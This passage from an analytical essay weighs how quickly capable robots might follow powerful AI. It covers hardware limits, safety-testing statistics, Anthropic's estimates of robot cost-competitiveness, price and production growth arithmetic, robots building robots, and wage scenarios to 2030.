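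Together, the experiments support Amodei on every part of robot control that comes before the robot touches an object. General training has taught models to use unfamiliar hardware very quickly, and it may also teach them to plan. Pushing a ball gently, sealing a bag and starting a screw thread remain hard, and so far robots have improved at such tasks mostly through demonstrations and practice.

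### If control were solved

Newman's list of the shortcomings robots still have also includes many hardware problems. Better software would reduce some of them, but even a perfect controller would need a robot that is durable, has enough power and is safe to stand next to.

Hands are the hardest part of a robot to build. Newman finds that no robot hand combines the flexibility, strength, sensitivity and reliability of a human hand. Copying the joints isn't the main difficulty, since a human hand has roughly two dozen ways to bend and some robot hands have as many as 27. Some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip, but the sensors don't survive heavy use.

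Cameras may partly replace touch sensors. In the Scientific American interview, Holson describes a robot that spreads peanut butter and judges force by watching its rubber fingers bend and the knife press into the bread. He says this works "way better" than he expected. This counts against Brooks's argument about touch, although cameras won't help when the fingers are hidden inside a bag. AI could speed up the design of fingers and sensors much more than it could speed up wear tests.

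Two-legged robots typically run for a few hours before they need charging. Newman doesn't consider this serious, because owners can swap batteries or run a cable. Heat surprised him more. A human-sized robot produces about twice as much heat as a person and can't sweat. Stronger motors produce more heat and drain the battery faster. Engineers can simulate heat fairly well, so better AI should considerably shorten the work of managing it, with a few days of physical testing at the end. UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which delays its responses, while a computer inside the robot uses its battery and heats it further.

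Safety near people depends on both software and weight. A self-driving car in trouble can usually brake, but a humanoid that freezes may leave a pan on the stove or fall on the person it was helping. Holson prefers a body with arms on a wheeled base, which stays upright when the power fails. AI can help a robot keep its distance, and Infobae reports that with Gemini Robotics 2.5, safe task completion near people rose by 43%. Without the original rate, this figure doesn't show how often the robot was still unsafe.

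Proving that a robot is safe takes time whatever designed it. By a standard rule of statistics, if engineers want 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once in *N* hours, they need about 3*N* hours without one. For one failure in 10,000 hours:

3 × 10,000 = 30,000 hours

A hundred robots working around the clock could finish the test in 12½ days if nothing went wrong and nobody changed the design, so the time required is less of an obstacle than it sounds. But the test wouldn't catch a gear that breaks after six months, and adding robots wouldn't reveal that fault any sooner.

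### Results that would move each side

The strongest evidence for a short lag would be an independent test of a robot in 30 homes it had never seen, for an eight-hour day in each. At 50 chores a day, it would attempt 1,500 chores. If it finished 99% of them at a useful speed and with no remote operator, it would fail 15 times in 240 hours, and LeCun would have little reason to say that nobody knows how to make robots smart enough to be useful. If the robot had only cameras and still handled zippers, eggs and light bulbs, Brooks would have to give up his argument about touch.

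Reaching 99% wouldn't by itself confirm Amodei's reasoning, because a company might do it by collecting enormous amounts of robot data. To test his reasoning, researchers could train two action models on identical robot data, starting one from a 2024 vision-language model and the other from the best one available, then compare them at the same speed on tasks neither had practiced. If the newer vision-language model made the robot much better at screwing in a bulb, people who expect a long lag should shorten their estimates. If it only made the robot better at finding the bulb, Amodei should expect a lag of more than a year or two.

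## How fast capable robots can be built and pay for themselves

Even a robot that handled eggs, zippers and light bulbs perfectly would have to cost less than the worker it replaces, and be built in large numbers. Today's robots nearly always cost more. In *What work can robots do?* (30 September 2026), Anthropic estimated that robots can do about three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

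Most of the gap between forty years and Amodei's "year or two" comes from the assumption that prices fall by about 3% a year. Humanoid prices have recently fallen much faster.

### Where a robot can do the job

Anthropic's researchers used Claude to rate about 19,000 tasks from some 900 occupations by the setting in which today's robots could do them. The lowest level is for tasks that no robot can do anywhere. The second is for tasks a robot can do only in a place built for it, such as an assembly line. The third is for tasks a robot can do in fairly orderly workplaces such as warehouses, and the highest is for tasks it can do in unpredictable places such as streets. The researchers then weighted the tasks by how long they take and how many people do them.

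Physical tasks make up 46% of American working time, according to El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026), a Spanish column on the study. Multiplying by that figure gives the last column of the table.

| Where today's robots can do the task | Share of physical tasks | Share of all working time |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 26.3% | 12.1% |
| Only in a place built for the robot | 49.8% | 22.9% |
| In orderly workplaces or unpredictable places | 23.9% | 11.0% |

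The last two rows add up to the three-quarters of physical tasks, or 34% of all working time, but robots could do two-thirds of that work only if someone rebuilt the workplace around them. This is how robots can be "able" to do most physical work even though Google DeepMind's robot still fails to seal a ziplock bag more than half the time.

The ratings are also judgments about robots, not results from trials. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) warn that a robot that seems to have mastered a task in a demonstration may prove unreliable when deployed. They therefore look at reliability, speed, cost and how well robots adapt to new conditions. A robot could do well in Anthropic's ratings and badly on any of these.

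Driving and warehouse jobs are rated the most exposed to robots, with taxi drivers highest at an average of 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Robots can do little of a nurse's or a general repairer's work, even in highly controlled surroundings. Workers in the most exposed jobs earn $22.88 an hour, compared with $52.97 for those in unexposed jobs, and their unemployment rate is more than twice as high. Language models affect almost the opposite group of workers. An office worker who loses her job to AI and becomes a truck driver would enter one of the occupations that robots can already do best.

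Anthropic also measured how quickly robots have gained abilities. Each year they have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't do. If that continued, the 26.3% now out of reach would shrink only slightly in two years, and by a little more than half in forty:

26.3% × 0.98² ≈ 25.3%, and 26.3% × 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 11.7%

By this measure, nothing in the record of robotics resembles the revolution Amodei expects within a year or two of powerful AI. For that to happen, the rate would have to change abruptly, as he predicts it will.

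### What the work costs

Hand packing is one of the few jobs a robot can already do for less money than a person. The robot costs $45,400 a year, compared with $49,000 for a human packer. El Español reports that robots cost between 3.8 and almost 6 times as much as human welders, cleaners and dishwashers.

Factories have used welding robots for decades, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the quality of the work, as the South Korean reporter 최 (2026) explains in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. Automating all of that costs about five times as much as employing a person. A general-purpose robot could make this much cheaper, because one machine could do the odd jobs that now need several.

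It helps to put the 0.3% in dollars. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the American economy produces over $30 trillion a year, and about 60% of that goes to workers. If the tasks where robots are cost-competitive paid as well as the average task, the work at stake would be worth:

$30 trillion × 0.6 × 0.003 = $54 billion a year

At a 10% share it would be $1.8 trillion. Both figures are probably too high, because the jobs most exposed to robots pay less than average. To earn trillions, as Amodei expects, the robotics industry would therefore need roughly a 10% share in the United States, large sales abroad, or new kinds of work that nobody pays people to do now.

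### Testing the 40 years

A price that falls by 3% a year for 40 years ends up at about 30% of where it started:

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

The study therefore implies that robots become competitive for a tenth of job tasks once they cost about 30% of what they cost today. How long that takes depends on how fast prices fall:

years = ln(0.30) ÷ ln(1 − yearly fall)

Anthropic also estimated that a 20% price cut would raise the competitive share to only 0.8% of working time. The table gives the time to reach both prices. The 40-year figure is Anthropic's, and the others are calculated from it.

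| Yearly fall in price | Time until robots are 20% cheaper (share 0.8%) | Time until they cost 30% of today's price (share 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.3 years | 40 years |
| 15% | 1.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 40% | 5 months | 2.4 years |

Humanoid prices have fallen at rates much closer to those in the lower two rows. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, reprinted from The Economist, reports that the average Unitree humanoid cost 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 and 166,400 yuan in 2025. That is a drop of 72% in two years, or about 47% a year. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says his laboratory's first humanoid cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s and an equivalent Chinese machine now costs around $50,000. That is a drop of about 14% a year over 20 years.

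If all robot costs fell as fast as Unitree's prices, the 40 years would shrink to about two, or to about eight at Righetti's rate. Neither is a safe forecast. Unitree's average price fell partly because the company began selling smaller and simpler models, and a price can't halve every year for long because the metal, motors and batteries still cost money. Righetti's comparison is the better guide because it covers a longer period and similar machines, although it is based on one laboratory's purchases.

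A more serious objection is that the price of a humanoid doesn't measure the cost of getting work done. The packing robot in Anthropic's study costs $45,400 a year, nearly twice the average purchase price of a Unitree humanoid in 2025. The two machines are very different, and the Unitree can't pack boxes all year. A company that wants a robot to do that also has to pay for things such as installation, maintenance and programming.

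Suppose the robot itself accounts for half the cost of automating a job and gets 40% cheaper every year, while the other half gets only 3% cheaper. The total would reach 30% of today's level when:

0.5 × 0.6ᵗ + 0.5 × 0.97ᵗ ≈ 0.30

which takes about 17 years. After five or six years the robot costs almost nothing and the company is still waiting for everything else to get cheaper. This is the same trap as in the drug program, where AI shortened the thinking but not the waiting.

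AI could plausibly reduce the other half too, though it won't help much with worn parts such as gears. Programming a robot for a new job takes skilled engineers, so if Claude's speed in the robot-dog trials by Ilie and colleagues carries over to factories, part of the installation cost could fall very fast.

### What the forecast leaves out

Anthropic's 40-year forecast extrapolates from a period when people did all the engineering, and it includes no speed-up from AI. Amodei's estimate of a year or two starts when powerful AI exists and can design better robots. Both could be right under their own assumptions. The study's forecast is also about price, so if Amodei meant that capable robots will exist a year or two after powerful AI, he could be right even if almost nobody can afford one.

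The two conflict more if he meant that robots will soon earn trillions. His range for robotics ends in early 2031. For robots to be competitive in a tenth of job tasks by then, their costs would have to fall by about 24% a year from the date of the study. That would be remarkable but not absurd, since it is eight times the historical rate and faster than Righetti's comparison implies, but only half the rate of Unitree's recent price cuts.

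Anthropic also lists capabilities, people's preferences and regulations as barriers, so robots might go unused even at the right price. A family, for example, may prefer a human carer who costs twice as much. The 40-year estimate leaves out these barriers, which makes it too optimistic, but it also leaves out AI, which makes it too pessimistic. Nobody can say yet which omission matters more, though a forecast that leaves out AI is a poor basis for predicting the 2060s.

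### Ten million robots a year

Cheap robots also have to exist in large numbers. Firm figures for humanoid output are scarce. Unitree's total of more than 5,500 for 2025 is its own count, Tesla doesn't publish one, and Cotra's figure of about 10,000 a year for all factories was a remark in a discussion. A full count for 2026 can't exist until the year is over. Taking 10,000 a year as a rough starting point, the time needed to reach a given output is:

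t = ln(target ÷ current output) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Ten million robots a year, Tesla's long-term aim for its Texas line, is a thousand times the starting figure. If output grows by 50% a year, or doubles every year, this takes:

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(1.5) ≈ 17 years, and ln(1,000) ÷ ln(2) ≈ 10 years

The world would reach ten million robots a year in about 2036 in the faster case and 2043 in the slower one. The poor data on current production makes only a small difference. If the industry already makes 20,000 a year, the faster case takes nine years instead of ten.

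If output doubled every year, factories would make about 320,000 humanoids in 2031, the end of Amodei's range. To make ten million that year, they would have to quadruple output five years in a row. A small industry can grow that fast for a year or two, but in the final year this one would have to raise annual output by more than seven million robots. If Amodei's robotics date meant robots in wide use, it would require this kind of growth or many useful robots that aren't humanoids.

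Growth in output also makes each robot cheaper, because manufacturers learn as they go. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubles. If the figure for robots were 20%, an assumption, then reaching 30% of today's price would take:

ln(0.30) ÷ ln(0.8) ≈ 5.5 doublings

That means building about 44 times as many robots as the world has built so far. At one doubling a year, it would take five and a half years, and robots would be competitive for a tenth of job tasks in about 2032. But someone would have to buy all the robots made before then, while they were still too expensive for most jobs.

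### Robots that build robots

The case for much faster growth is that robots could supply the labor to make more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organization Forethought, make this case in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They imagine three stages that would follow once AI has automated cognitive work.

In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them and runs their organization. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the human workers, and factories full of them build more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology such a system could copy itself about once a year, and faster as the technology improved. In the third, very small machines build things from tiny parts and multiply much faster, as small living things do.

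The first stage matters for the robotics lag because it needs no robots. Lee also imagines AI directing people, but he still expects robots to be slow to arrive. Davidson and Hadshar think the directed workers would build the robots, which would shorten the lag.

Why might a robot workforce double in a year? Roughly speaking, its growth depends on how much a robot produces compared with what it costs to add another:

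yearly growth = value of a robot's work in a year ÷ cost of one more robot and everything it needs

Suppose a robot does $50,000 worth of work a year after its running costs, and another robot costs $50,000. If the owners spend everything on more robots, the workforce grows by 100% a year, which means it doubles. Now suppose that each robot also needs $150,000 of buildings, machine tools, mines and power stations. Growth falls to 25% a year, and the workforce takes about three years to double:

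50,000 ÷ 200,000 = 25%, and ln(2) ÷ ln(1.25) ≈ 3.1 years

These numbers are invented, but the size of the second cost is a main point of dispute. A robot in a finished factory pays for itself quickly, but a robot economy also has to build the factory and the steelworks that supply it. Both examples also assume that robots last. If a robot wears out after a year, the first workforce only replaces itself and never grows.

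Some people in robotics expect robots to start building robots soon. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the California robotics lab Pantograph, told The Economist that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble other robots like itself. The reasoning is that once robots can reliably perform individual dexterous tasks, AI is already good enough to chain them together. But assembly is only the last step in making a robot. The motors, gears and chips would still come from ordinary factories staffed by people, so the supply of parts would limit how much faster robots could be made.

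#### Parts

The consumer drone industry has created a market for small, strong, efficient motors, and electric cars have improved batteries. Robot makers can use both, so they don't have to start every supply chain from nothing. But industrial work wears out ordinary parts very quickly. Reflex, a company in Brooklyn that makes a two-meter robot on a wheeled base, wants every wire in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. That sounds like plenty, but a wire that bends once a second for 16 hours a day reaches it in under a year:

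20,000,000 ÷ (16 × 3,600) ≈ 347 days

#### Factories

Making ten million robots a year would take nearly ten production lines the size of Tesla's first high-volume one. Building them at the same time mainly takes money, which investors have been providing generously. Unitree's shares rose by more than 400% on their first day of trading in August 2026. But a company would be unwise to build ten lines while engineers are still redesigning the fingers, because each change would require new tools on all ten. Growth may therefore be slow until a design is settled and then very fast, a pattern that a constant growth rate doesn't show.

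#### Demand

Companies are already building more humanoids than they can usefully employ. When an interviewer for Nautilus asked why China builds almost 80% of the world's humanoids if they cost more than human wages there, the interviewee replied that the robots are "not being deployed to do useful work". Over 60% of the robots that manufacturers shipped between January and June 2026 were for shows, research and data collection, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in Hindustan Times.

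Data collection is the most interesting of these uses, because it gives companies a reason to pay for a robot that can't yet earn money by working. In San Francisco, the start-up Asimov sends a cleaner covered in sensors to a customer's home. The first three hours are free and later visits start at $10 an hour, since recording the same home again is worth less to the company. Its rival Tau Robotics sends a humanoid robot and charges $60 an hour. Some customers will evidently pay a high price for the experience of having a robot clean their house.

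This kind of demand probably won't be enough for the industry to build millions of robots. A Californian robotics executive estimates that 10,000 robots could gather training data faster than YouTube adds video. If that's right, a company needs only thousands of robots for data. Remote operators could create some of the missing demand, because a robot that needs help one hour in ten may be worth buying long before it can work alone. Some companies already pay workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery vehicles that mostly drive themselves.

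The three objections don't rule out an industrial explosion, because Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI has already automated cognitive work, including the design of motors and factories. Superhuman engineers might produce a durable robot hand in a year. But the objections make it hard to see how the explosion could begin within a year or two of powerful AI, because the loop needs robots that are reliable, general and cheaper than people, and the first generation is unlikely to be all three.

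### What a long lag would do to wages

In September 2026, Anthropic's economists published economic scenarios to 2030 in which AI transforms office work while people still do the physical work. By leaving out highly capable robots, the economists in effect assume that the robotics lag lasts at least until 2030, though they don't forecast its length.

In the modest scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did, and the economy is 1.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, though people still do most of it without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself, probably after learning to improve itself. The table combines figures from Anthropic and Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic*, a Romanian report on the scenarios.

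| In 2030 | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy, compared with no AI | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Employment in knowledge work | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Knowledge workers' pay | About flat | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay | Higher | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of the economy | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Manual workers gain because they become the scarce part of every project. If AI designs a bridge and prepares the permits in a week, builders can start more bridges, and each one needs as many welders as before. Knowledge workers can't simply switch, because learning a trade and finding a job in it take time. In the extreme scenario an electrician's pay rises by about half relative to an analyst's:

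1.336 ÷ 0.885 ≈ 1.51

Workers as a whole gain almost nothing. Without AI, the economy in 2030 would be worth about $33.5 trillion, and workers would receive 60% of it. In the extreme scenario it is worth $44.4 trillion, and they receive 45.2%:

0.6 × 33.5 ≈ 20.1, and 0.452 × 44.4 ≈ 20.1

Both come to about $20 trillion. Manual workers gain what knowledge workers lose, and the owners of capital receive all the growth. The bad decade that Douglas and Bricken warned of would therefore begin with a large raise for people already in manual jobs. A longer lag would probably erode that raise, since former analysts would have time to retrain and compete for those jobs.

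The price of a robot caps what employers will pay for the same work, so robots would limit the raise sooner in some jobs than in others. A packer who earned a third more would cost her employer about $65,000 a year, while a robot already costs $45,400. A welder would be safe for much longer, because the robot costs about five times as much. For most manual jobs, the cap is still very high.

Higher wages would also make robots competitive sooner. If manual pay rose by a third and robots didn't get more expensive to make, robots could be competitive at about 40% of today's price instead of 30%. Even if prices fell by only 3% a year, robots would then reach the 10% share in about 30 years instead of 40. If a long lag raised manual pay, it would therefore partly correct itself, but at that rate too slowly to matter to anyone choosing a trade now.

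Some economists who reviewed a draft of the model thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, and some doubted that the occupations AI affects would shrink at all. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. If they are right, robots may also improve faster than the past trend, and manual workers could lose their advantage soon after gaining it. Anthropic attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, but its economists told Axios that it could become clear in the next year or two which path the economy is on (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).
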